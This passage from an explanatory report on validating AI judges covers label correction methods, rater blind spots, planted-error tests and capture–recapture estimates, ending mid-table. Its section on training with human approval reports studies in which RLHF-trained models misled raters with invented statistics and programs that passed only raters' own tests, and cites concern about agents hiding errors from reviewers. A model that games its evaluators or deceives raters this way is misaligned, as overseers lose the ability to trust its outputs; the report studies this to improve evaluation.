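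Making raters choose a single label can make the worse of two judges look better. Suppose raters label 100 comments, of which 60 are clear and 40 could go either way, and they label all 40 unclear comments "not toxic". The first judge gets every clear comment right but labels the unclear ones "toxic", so it agrees with the raters on 60 comments. The second judge gets 20 clear comments wrong but labels the unclear ones "not toxic", so it agrees with the raters on 80. Yet all 100 of the first judge's labels are acceptable, compared with 80 of the second judge's.

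*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recommends having raters and judges give a response set, which is every label that could reasonably apply. Evaluators calculate how often each label appears in the raters' sets and in the judge's, then average the squared differences. If 60% of raters include "toxic" for a comment and the judge includes it in 50% of its repeated runs, the squared difference for that label is (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.01.

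Guerdan and colleagues applied this idea to Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity labels. They used different measures to choose among five judges, then checked how often each chosen judge would agree with the human population on whether to allow a comment. Because the original raters had given only one label each, they had to assume how many of those who didn't choose "toxic" would also have accepted that label.

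| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Judge chosen by majority-label agreement | Judge chosen by response sets | Best of the five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Whether majority-label agreement is a good way to choose a judge depends on the assumed share, which nobody measured. At 30%, choosing by majority-label agreement yields a judge that makes the same decision as people 55% of the time, although another judge does so 84% of the time. Guerdan and colleagues emphasise that the chosen judge is 34% worse. But at 20% or below, choosing by majority-label agreement yields the best judge, and choosing by the response-set measure yields a much worse one.

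Mistral Small has the best score of the five judges under the 40% assumption, a perfect 1.00. A judge that labelled nearly everything toxic could get the same score if almost every comment counted as toxic under that assumption, so the score doesn't necessarily show good judgement.

The published version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, provides broader evidence from 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case, the judge chosen by the usual method was 31% worse than the one chosen using response sets.

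A cheaper solution is to add an option such as "both labels are reasonable" to the form. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per item on a form with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on a form that forced a choice. Raters shouldn't use the extra option when they haven't checked a fact. For example, the date in "Paris, founded in 1887" is false no matter how many people would accept it.

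### Correcting the judge's score

After checking a judge, evaluators can use the same human labels to correct the rate it reports. Suppose a judge flags 1,500 of 5,000 answers, or 30%. Raters and the judge both label another 300 answers drawn at random from the same source.

| | Raters: hallucination | Raters: no hallucination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: hallucination | 68 | 22 | 90 |
| Judge: no hallucination | 12 | 198 | 210 |
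| Total | 80 | 220 | 300 |

The judge's sensitivity is 68 / 80 = 85%, and its specificity is 198 / 220 = 90%. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which uses these two rates, gives:

corrected share = (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.75 = 26.7%

Prediction-powered inference estimates the judge's bias directly. It takes the judge's rate on the 5,000 answers and adds the difference between the raters' and the judge's rates on the 300:

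corrected share = 0.30 + (80 / 300 − 90 / 300) = 26.7%

The two methods give the same result because the judge flagged 30% of both sets. If it had flagged 33% of the 5,000 answers, the Rogan–Gladen formula would have given an estimate of 30.7% and prediction-powered inference 29.7%.

The raters also found hallucinations in 26.7% of their 300 answers, so both corrections give the same estimate as the human labels alone. The judge's labels can only make that estimate more precise.

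| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 30.0% | ±1.3 points |
| 300 human labels alone | 26.7% | ±5.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 26.7% | ±5.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 26.7% | ±4.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 26.7% | ±3.6 points |

The uncorrected figure is the most misleading, even though it has the narrowest margin of error. Its interval of 28.7% to 31.3% excludes the corrected estimate because the margin accounts for random variation in which answers were sampled, but not for the judge's mistakes.

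For prediction-powered inference, the margin comes from two sources of chance:

variance = J(1 − J) / N + D / n

J is the share of the N = 5,000 answers that the judge flags. D is the variance of the difference between the judge's label and the raters' label on the n = 300 answers. The difference is 1 for the 22 false alarms, −1 for the 12 misses and 0 for the rest, so D is 0.112. The variance of the estimate is 0.21 / 5,000 + 0.112 / 300 = 0.000416. Its square root, 0.0204, times 1.96 gives the margin of 4.0 points.

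For the Rogan–Gladen correction, P is the corrected share, and Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity:

variance = [J(1 − J) / 5,000 + P² × Se(1 − Se) / 80 + (1 − P)² × Sp(1 − Sp) / 220] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here the margin is slightly wider than for the human labels alone, because the correction uses the 300 answers only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to count how many the raters flagged. But the labelled sample doesn't need the same prevalence of hallucinations as the full set. Evaluators can therefore add extra hallucinations to measure sensitivity more precisely, as long as the judge is as likely to detect them as the ordinary ones. Prediction-powered inference, by contrast, needs a random sample or weights that correct for how evaluators chose the items.

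The last row of the table comes from a version of prediction-powered inference that gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative. The best weight here is about 0.66, on a scale where 0 ignores the judge's labels and 1 gives the ordinary version. At the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone, though in practice evaluators have to estimate the weight.

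A report could state the result as follows: "We estimate that raters would find a hallucination in 26.7% of answers (95% confidence interval 22.7% to 30.7%). The estimate uses prediction-powered inference with 300 human-labelled answers and 5,000 judge-labelled ones." The words "raters would find" matter because the interval doesn't account for mistakes in the human labels.

A correction can also be too uncertain to use. Crayton corrected the scorer separately for two prompts, using 48 labelled responses for each. This reduced the estimated difference between the prompts from 11.3 points to 3.2, but the 95% interval ran from −14.6 to 19.7. Labelling the matched cases directly gave a far more useful estimate of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8.

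### How many human labels a judge can save

In the worked example, the best-weighted estimate combines the judge's labels with 300 human labels and is as precise as an estimate from about 590 human labels alone. Labelling more answers with the judge would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would raise the equivalent only to 630.

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, even the best possible correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision. The result applies when labels are yes-or-no, the human labels are a random sample treated as the truth, and the corrected estimate must be unbiased. A slightly weaker version holds when the judge gives a graded score.

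Suppose a system hallucinates in 10% of its answers and its judge labels 10% of the answers wrongly. In the best case, the judge catches every hallucination and all its mistakes are false alarms, so half of its flags are wrong. Even then, combining 300 human labels with unlimited judge labels would estimate the hallucination rate only as precisely as 540 human labels alone. If the judge's mistakes were divided equally between misses and false alarms, the equivalent would be about 370 human labels.

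The judge in the worked example is more accurate than the system, because it agrees with the raters on 88.7% of the answers, while only 73.3% of the system's answers are free of hallucination. The twofold limit therefore doesn't apply, but the maximum gain is still only 2.1 times. In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found gains above two only when leading models judged much weaker ones. Evaluators most want to save human effort on new models, which are also the most likely to be as good as the judge.

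Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, found that a judge's reported confidence can be a poor guide to which items should get more human labels. GPT-5.6 Terra had to predict rolls of loaded three-sided dice from short descriptions. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, and 15 when the description was so informative that its predictions were almost perfect.

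Uncertainty about an item can also come from real disagreement among people, which more labels won't remove. Lail tried to separate this from uncertainty that more labels could reduce, using 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 human labels each. Collecting more labels for the tenth of items where the judge's reducible uncertainty seemed highest removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 when items were chosen by total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3 units, so the complicated method had little advantage. Whichever rule evaluators use, they still need a separate random sample to correct scores.

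## Why raters can miss the same errors as the systems they rate

The corrected hallucination rates in the previous section estimate what raters would find, so they exclude errors that raters overlook. How much this matters depends on whether raters overlook the same errors or different ones.

### What shared errors do to the figures

Suppose each rater catches 70% of the hallucinations in a set of answers, and the majority label becomes the reference label. If the raters' misses are independent, the chance that at least two of three raters catch a given hallucination is:

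0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78%

If five raters each catch 70% of hallucinations and their misses are independent, a majority vote catches 84%. But if they all miss the same 30%, five raters catch no more than one rater would. The middle column of the table shows a mixture of the two cases, in which all the raters miss the same fifth of the hallucinations and each independently catches 87.5% of the rest.

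| | Independent misses | One fifth hidden from everyone | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by one rater | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Caught by a majority of three | 78% | 77% | 70% |
| Caught by a majority of five | 84% | 79% | 70% |
| Caught by a majority of nine | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Hallucinations that two raters label alike | 58% | 82.5% | 100% |

The last row shows that raters agree perfectly where adding more of them is useless, which is the opposite of what evaluators might hope. The first two columns are almost identical for a panel of three, so evaluators could expect nine raters to catch 90% of hallucinations when they would catch only 80%. Weighting the votes with the Dawid–Skene model doesn't help catch the hidden fifth of hallucinations either.

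Shared misses also survive the correction of a judge's score. In the earlier example, raters found hallucinations in 80 of 300 answers, and the corrected rate was 26.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.7% to 30.7%. Suppose the raters raised no false alarms but missed 30% of the real cases, and the judge missed those too. The 80 answers are then only 70% of the real total:

true rate = 26.7% / 0.7 = 38.1%

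About 34 of the 300 answers contain a hallucination that neither the raters nor the judge recorded, so the true rate is far outside the confidence interval. The judge's measured sensitivity is also too high. The judge caught 68 of the 80 hallucinations that the raters found, or 85%, but there were about 114 in total, so its true sensitivity is about 60%.

The judge flagged 22 answers that the raters passed. If its errors were independent of the raters', it would have caught their misses as often as it caught other hallucinations, and those 34 misses alone would have produced about 29 such flags. The lower count would then be evidence against a rate as high as 38.1%. But if the judge misses the same hallucinations as the raters, the 22 flags can't be used to estimate how many the raters missed.

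Raters' misses can reverse the ranking of two systems, as a judge's errors can, if raters miss a larger share of one system's errors than of the other's. A constant miss rate doesn't change the ranking. Suppose one system hallucinates in 20% of its answers and raters miss 10% of those cases, so its measured rate is 18%. If another system hallucinates in 25% of its answers and raters miss 40% of those cases, its measured rate is 15%, and the worse system gets the better score.

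### Four routes to a shared error

Raters who see a model's suggestions may copy its mistakes. Evaluators can prevent this by hiding the suggestions, but raters who work without them can still miss the same errors as the systems they rate, for the four reasons below.

| Route | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Raters lack the knowledge or time to see the mistake | A rater without medical training passes a plausible but wrong drug dose | Direct, for lay people and people in a hurry |
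| Raters and models have the same misconceptions or sources | A model repeats a popular myth that the rater also believes | Indirect; lacking for people who check answers |
| Training on human approval favours errors that people miss | A model learns to support a wrong answer with invented statistics | Direct for small, older models; lacking for current ones |
| Raters misread the guideline in the same way | Both raters count a request for clarification as a wrong answer | Direct, from one audit |

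### Mistakes that raters can't see

A rater who can't tell whether an answer is right may accept it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether time for research prevents this. They gave 106 UK freelancers 48 questions, each with two possible answers, about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then saw GPT-4's answer, revised their estimates, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI tools, and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It had answered 75% of the questions correctly.

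After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they did respond somewhat to the evidence. Each participant spent about 16 hours on the research, and their final answers were right 74% of the time. They would have scored 75% by accepting all of GPT-4's answers without checking.

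The participants' explanations suggest why. Many took it as confirmation when they found no contradicting evidence, and one reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". A rater who does this when labelling hallucinations will mark a claim "supported" when it should be "can't verify".

Half of the participants also received six research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check each of its answers. This group was right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the others. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, specialists judged only 39% of its research questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. The questions a model writes about its own wrong answer may therefore not help a checker find the mistake.

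The experiment tested non-specialists on answers from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and only 12 of those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues note that experts might show less bias. No comparison group researched the questions without first seeing GPT-4's answer, so some of the misplaced confidence may have come from unhelpful web pages rather than a bias towards that answer. Raters who have a verified reference answer are also in a much better position than these participants.

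Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 study in which people who consulted a language model had outperformed both the model and unaided people. They suggest that many participants had answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy makes sense for a quiz, but a rater who uses it to label a model's output catches errors only on familiar topics, and the model's other errors end up in the reference labels.

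### Misconceptions that people and models share

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and raters check claims against websites that may have been in the training data. A popular falsehood could therefore mislead the model, the rater and the automated judge. This is plausible, but the available evidence is mostly about people and models answering questions, not people checking a model's answers.

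*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing one word in an everyday problem can lead both people and models to get it wrong. Both do well on a problem about soup when the right answer is that it gets "warmer", but worse when the soup is on the table and the right answer is "colder". The models' successes and failures were also very consistent across models. A rater who would wrongly answer "warmer" could easily accept that answer from a model, although seeing it written down might also make the rater reconsider.

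*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) compared the kinds of errors that people and models made on 56 reasoning tasks. The mix of error types was similar, but the order of the material affected models less, and less consistently, than it affected people. Even with a similar mix, people and models may still fail on different items, just as two accountants might each make half their mistakes in addition and half in copying without ever getting the same entry wrong.

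A better measure of overlap compares errors question by question. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) describes such a test for 3,202 multiple-choice questions, which students had answered correctly about 60% of the time. When a model chooses a wrong option, the test checks whether most of the students who erred chose the same one. On a question with three wrong options, a model choosing among them at random would match the students a third of the time. A higher rate would be good evidence of shared misconceptions, but it may not apply to raters, who can usually consult sources that students in an exam cannot.

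### How training on approval can hide errors

Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model so its answers get high predicted ratings. If raters notice clumsy mistakes but miss subtle ones, this process will discourage the clumsy ones and may reward the subtle ones.

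*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In one, a version of LLaMA-2-7B answered two-option questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choices. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, a version of DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could test it on their own inputs.

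The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count false approvals, which are wrong outputs that people accepted as correct. Several people had determined the answers to the reading questions without a time limit, and each program had to pass an average of 34 tests.

| Task and source of the training signal | False approvals, before and after RLHF | All wrong judgements, before and after RLHF | Rise in overall approval |
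|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

False approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last, although the models' accuracy barely improved. An evaluator who relied on these raters' judgements would have concluded that training had improved the models.

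Before the model was trained, people approved a little under half of its wrong reading answers, close to the rate expected from guessing. Afterwards they approved about two-thirds, so the model's arguments were misleading them. Some arguments contained invented statistics. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

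Wen and colleagues found that people made more mistakes judging a model's outputs after it had been through RLHF, and carelessness doesn't explain the increase. People used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The increase was also widespread, affecting between 71% and 90% of raters depending on the experiment. When models were trained on actual correctness instead, people accepted wrong outputs much less often, which points to the flawed training signal as the cause.

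The study is now a historical result about two small models. Three minutes is also very little time to check an argument against a long passage, and people with an hour might have caught many of the errors. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests rather than for winning human approval. The study used the easiest tests because people in a pilot had mostly written simple ones. That experiment therefore shows what happens when a model trains against a weak check that resembles human checking.

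Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current models and unhurried experts. The nearest later test is *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which also compared a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's responses received the top rating, an increase of 48%. In a marketplace test, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements all became more common. Satisfaction and misleading language therefore rose together, but these figures don't measure how often people believed something false.

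*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) offers weaker evidence about what makes people approve an answer. Over three rounds of rating chatbot answers, raters often confused correctness with relevance or consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on how an answer was written and accepted well-presented mistakes. The researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so they couldn't isolate the cause of this shift.

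The concern may grow as models take on work that is harder to check. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that when AI agents do safety research, training on human approval will concentrate their errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They did not measure this effect, but Wen and colleagues' results show that training on human approval can have this kind of effect.

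### When raters misread the guideline in the same way

Raters can also share an error that is unrelated to what they know. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five language models 142 factual questions, each in a complete form and in a form that left out what the question was about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" A sensible response to the second version is to ask which chief the user means.

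The scoring rubric counted a reply that only asked for clarification or declined to answer as "abstained", separate from "correct" and "incorrect". Two of the researchers labelled the replies. They agreed on 92.5% of the 120 factual replies that both labelled, with a kappa of 0.853.

Before analysing the data, the researchers compared the labels with the rubric's categories. They found that 19 of the 120 replies only asked for clarification, and that both raters had wrongly labelled all 19 "incorrect". These shared errors had counted as agreement. The raters therefore agreed on the correct label for at most 92 of the 120 replies, or 77%.

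The team then used an AI assistant to help review all 468 factual replies that contained clarification or refusal language. They changed 247 labels to "abstained", about one in six of all the factual labels. The incomplete questions accounted for 238 of these changes.

Under the audited labels, models sought clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions, and 52.0% of the answers they attempted were wrong. If all 238 of the clarification requests and refusals had stayed "incorrect", the error rate would have been about 68%, and models that had responded sensibly would have appeared to be hallucinating. The actual rate under the old labels was slightly lower because the raters had marked a few of the clarification requests "correct". Sadi and colleagues had already released figures based on the old labels, which the new figures replace.

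Another part of the study shows how high agreement can leave a misreading unnoticed. The same raters labelled how much uncertainty each reply expressed, and at first their kappa was only 0.498. This low agreement led them to reread the definitions and label the replies again, after which they agreed perfectly. The correctness labels had a high kappa from the start, so the agreement figures gave them no reason to reread that part of the rubric.

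The audit is direct evidence that two raters can depart from a guideline in the same way, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. Both raters co-wrote the study and may have discussed the task in ways that independent raters wouldn't. The review also searched only for clarification and refusal language, so it couldn't have found other misreadings. An automated judge tuned to match the raters would have learned their mistake, whereas one given the original rubric might have labelled these replies correctly.

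### How independent human errors are

Several studies suggest that models err more like one another than like people, which weakens the case that raters and models share errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
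| Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected from random choices | 33% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues found that language models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. This makes a second model a weak check on the first. Using one model's answers to mark the others overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the marker, because wrong answers that matched the marker's were counted as correct.

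Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options accounted for three-quarters of all mistakes, two unrelated models would choose the same wrong answer 59% of the time when both were wrong. People might choose that option as well. The leaderboards contain no human answers, so they can't show whether people's errors are any more independent of the models' errors.

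*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares judges with human labels. Three language models scored texts on graded criteria, alongside Jev, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for the permitted answers rather than text. The table shows agreement as quadratic weighted kappa. The last column compares each rater with the average of the other raters.

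| Material | Between judges | Judges and human labels | Between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single chatbot turns | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole chatbot dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies in conversations about set topics | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Replies in conversations with invented personas | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

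The judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels in every row, and more than the raters agreed among themselves in five of the six rows with a comparison. Their errors also overlapped. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the 84 wrong labels Jev was most confident about, 12 from each set of material. The three language models gave the same wrong label as Jev in 242 of 252 cases (96.0%), compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. With a second decision model in Jev's place, the rate was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%.

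But a label counts as wrong here only because it differs from the human label. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters had disagreed. The judges may also have lacked scoring conventions that the raters knew. On the essays, 36.3% of the human labels were in the top two levels, but Jev and the language models each put at most 4.2% of their labels there. Rao and Callison-Burch say their data can't separate these explanations from shared training or a literal reading of the criteria.

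Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, found a similar split when people and models rated health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The two automated judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other, but only about 0.13 with the human scores. The human raters weren't medical experts and had no reference answers. They judged accuracy by whether the information seemed trustworthy, so they may have disagreed with the automated judges without catching more medical errors.

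People's errors also seem to be partly independent of one another. Individual TRIVIA+ raters were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their errors had been fully independent, two such raters giving yes-or-no labels would have been right on 92% of the labels they agreed on. If they had always made the same errors, the figure would have stayed at 77%. The actual 89% is much closer to the figure for independent errors, but the comparison is rough because the TRIVIA+ raters had more than two labels to choose from.

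These studies are a good reason to keep people in the evaluation, because a human rater probably adds more new information than another language model would. They are weaker evidence that people catch what models miss. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make "alien mistakes", which no human researcher would make and which reviewers may therefore not look for. In their example, an agent tests whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals and names the test file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the purpose of the test to the model. A reviewer could easily overlook this mistake because people would rarely make it.

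Testing whether people and automated judges miss the same errors would require both groups to check the same items separately, using a set of errors that researchers had already verified. If each group missed 30% of the errors independently, both would miss the same 9%. Any overlap above 9% would measure their tendency to miss the same errors. None of these studies reports that figure for hallucinations or faulty reasoning.

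## Finding and reducing shared errors

Comparing labels can't reveal errors that raters share with one another or with an automated judge. Evaluators can instead test raters on known errors, estimate how many errors all the raters missed from the overlap in the errors they found, recheck labels that seemed settled, or use evidence the raters didn't have.

### Planting errors

The most direct test is to put errors into sound answers and count how many the raters catch. Suppose evaluators change a date, name or dose in 40 carefully checked answers, then mix these into the raters' ordinary work. If the raters catch 28, their estimated sensitivity is 28 / 40 = 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 82%.

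Evaluators can use this figure to correct a hallucination rate. In the earlier example, raters found 80 hallucinations, and correcting for a sensitivity of 70% raised the estimate to about 114, with a range of 98 to 147 based on the confidence interval for sensitivity. The correction assumes that raters catch natural errors as often as planted ones. Planted errors may be easier to catch, as inserted errors were for trained detectors. If so, the corrected number is still too low.

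Planted errors should therefore resemble the mistakes that the system makes. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, a 2026 audit of AI reviewers, planted several kinds of error in research manuscripts. One edit changed a speed-up in the abstract from 2.25× to 2.5×, contradicting the results. Another changed a claim that a method performed about as well as earlier ones into a claim that it beat them all. A third made the researchers appear to have tested their model on its own training data. Some kinds are easier to catch than others, so a single average depends on the mix planted, and evaluators should report sensitivity for each kind.

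Raters may also notice an error without changing their own ratings. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an automated judge's assessments of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. However, they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the judge was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right. Evaluators should therefore check the final labels as well as the objections.

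The same test works on automated judges. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers added deliberate mistakes to a table of details from published sources and had a model check it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and none of the 40 entries moved to the wrong row or column.

Evaluators shouldn't reveal in the prompt how many errors they have planted. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) compared prompts with and without this information. When the prompt included the number, GPT-5.4's score for reporting the right number of errors rose from 0.582 to 0.988, but its score for finding the right errors rose only from 0.201 to 0.202.

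### Using errors that experts have verified

Evaluators can avoid some of the artificiality by using mistakes that models made on their own and experts later identified. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of long answers in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, with expert notes on the specific errors.

The notes matter because a rater can reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason. The medical dataset contains 160 flawed answers, all with unintentional model errors. One clinician who reviewed them identified the right error in 34% of the answers, while the best model did so in 80%.

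The 34% is one clinician's score on unusually difficult questions, measured against a reference that several clinicians had contributed to, so it doesn't show that clinicians miss two-thirds of medical errors. A language model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and it may have rejected some good answers. On the Lojban questions, the human experts and the best model both identified about 87% of the errors.

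Programming arguments that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning were harder. People identified the flaw in 26% of these arguments, and the best model identified it in 40%. Tests of raters' reasoning should include such cases, because a test containing only arguments with wrong conclusions would probably overstate how often raters catch faulty reasoning.

Experts or models deliberately wrote some of the flaws in the other datasets. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real use may differ from these.

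### When everyone misses a known error

If nobody catches a supposed error, the raters and models may share a blind spot, or it may not be an error. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) give evidence of both in *Tampered ML*. They built 1,858 pairs of proposals for machine-learning experiments. One proposal in each pair described an experiment from a published paper, and the other was a copy into which a language model had introduced a flaw, typically by changing about 2% of the text. The models under test had to choose the sounder proposal regardless of which came first.

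Reviewers with graduate-level training checked 210 pairs, 128 of them from the benchmark and the rest from a broader pool. They first chose between the proposals without knowing which was the original. They then saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real and important.

| How many of three top models chose correctly | Pairs reviewed | Flaws upheld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 52 (66%) |
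| One | 43 | 32 (74%) |
| Two | 47 | 44 (94%) |
| All three | 41 | 38 (93%) |

About a third of the apparent blind spots therefore weren't clear errors. In most rejected pairs, the reviewers agreed that the edit changed the experiment but didn't agree that it made the experiment clearly worse. Counting all 79 pairs in the first row as model failures would exaggerate the problem, but discarding them would lose 52 real flaws that all three models missed. After weighting the groups by their size in the benchmark, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of its flaws are valid.

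Only one person reviewed each pair, and that person saw the explanation of the flaw before giving a verdict. A persuasive explanation could have led some reviewers to accept a doubtful flaw as real, so 66% may be too high.

Side-by-side comparison also makes flaws easier to find than in ordinary work. When the models scored each proposal separately, their accuracy was 4 to 19 percentage points lower. Telling them that one proposal contained a flaw helped them find it. Human raters may also search harder when they suspect a test, so items with planted errors should look like ordinary items.

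### Estimating what two raters both missed

Evaluators can also estimate the number of missed errors without planting any. The method is called capture–recapture, and researchers have used it to estimate the number of homeless deaths in France from two incomplete sources. Two raters search the same answers separately. Evaluators then verify the errors they report and count how many both raters found:

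estimated total = first rater's errors × second rater's errors / errors found by both

If one rater finds 60 errors and another finds 50, with 40 in common, the first rater has found 40 of the second rater's 50 errors, which suggests a sensitivity of 80%. The first rater's 60 errors should then be 80% of the total, so the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 40 = 75. Together the raters have found 70 different errors, so an estimated five remain unseen.

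This estimate works only if each rater is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other rater finds it. Suppose the answers contain 100 errors, and 25 of them rest on a misconception that both raters hold. One rater could still find 60 of the other 75 errors and the second 50, with 40 in common. The estimate would still be 75, which implies that the raters missed five errors, when they actually missed 30. The estimate would be the same if the misconception hid 250 errors, because the overlap doesn't reflect errors that neither rater can recognise.

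A similar problem arises when some errors are harder to catch than others, even if none are impossible to catch. Suppose there are 50 obvious errors, which each rater has a 90% chance of catching, and 50 subtle ones, which each has a 20% chance of catching. On average, each rater finds 55 errors, with 42.5 in common, so the estimated total is about 71 instead of 100. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* describes the same effect in disease reporting, where severe cases are more likely to be recorded.

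In this example, estimating obvious and subtle errors separately would give the right total, with 50 of each. In practice, evaluators can sort errors by type, such as wrong dates and missing warnings, but they can't always tell from the type how hard an error was to notice.

The estimate can also be too high. If one rater concentrates on dates and the other on calculations, they will find few of the same errors, even if together they find nearly all of them. False alarms also inflate the estimate. If each rater in the first example also reported ten false alarms, with none in common, and nobody checked them, the estimate would be 70 × 60 / 40 = 105.

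*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because a third can help show whether the other two are independent. But a third rater who shares the other two's misconception wouldn't help. A person and an automated judge may be a better pair than two similar people, since their errors seem to overlap less. Even then, evaluators should treat the estimate as a minimum if shared errors are the main concern.

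### Rechecking labels that models dispute

Models can also identify labels to recheck. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, tried this on QAGS-C and SummEval, which contain 235 and 1,600 news summaries labelled for faithfulness. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each summary, gave a reason and quoted any unsupported text they found. Two of the researchers then reviewed summaries on which the two models and the original label did not all agree, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

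When GPT-5 Mini and Gemini both disagreed with the original label, the final label matched the models in 71% of the reviewed QAGS-C cases and 87% of those from SummEval. Under the new QAGS-C labels, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%. On SummEval, their accuracy rose by an estimated 2.3 and 3.8 percentage points, respectively, assuming the 142 unreviewed conflicts would have been resolved like the reviewed ones.

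Some of the original labels were probably wrong, but the design favoured the models. The reviewers saw the models' reasons before deciding, which can sway raters. They also used their own definitions of hallucination, so some label changes may reflect a new criterion instead of a corrected mistake.

The models' labels could help decide the reference labels used to score them. If the two reviewers still disagreed after discussion, the final label came from a vote among the reviewers, the two models and the original label. The reviewers' votes cancelled out, so if the models agreed, their label became the final one. This could have decided at most five labels in QAGS-C and 17 in SummEval, because the reviewers agreed on the others from the start.

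A bigger problem is that nobody reviewed the 194 QAGS-C summaries on which the models and the original label agreed, and any errors they shared would be among those. The effect of leaving out such cases is easier to see in a hypothetical example with one model and 1,000 answers.

| | Answers |
|---|---|
| Label and model both right | 850 |
| Only the label wrong | 50 |
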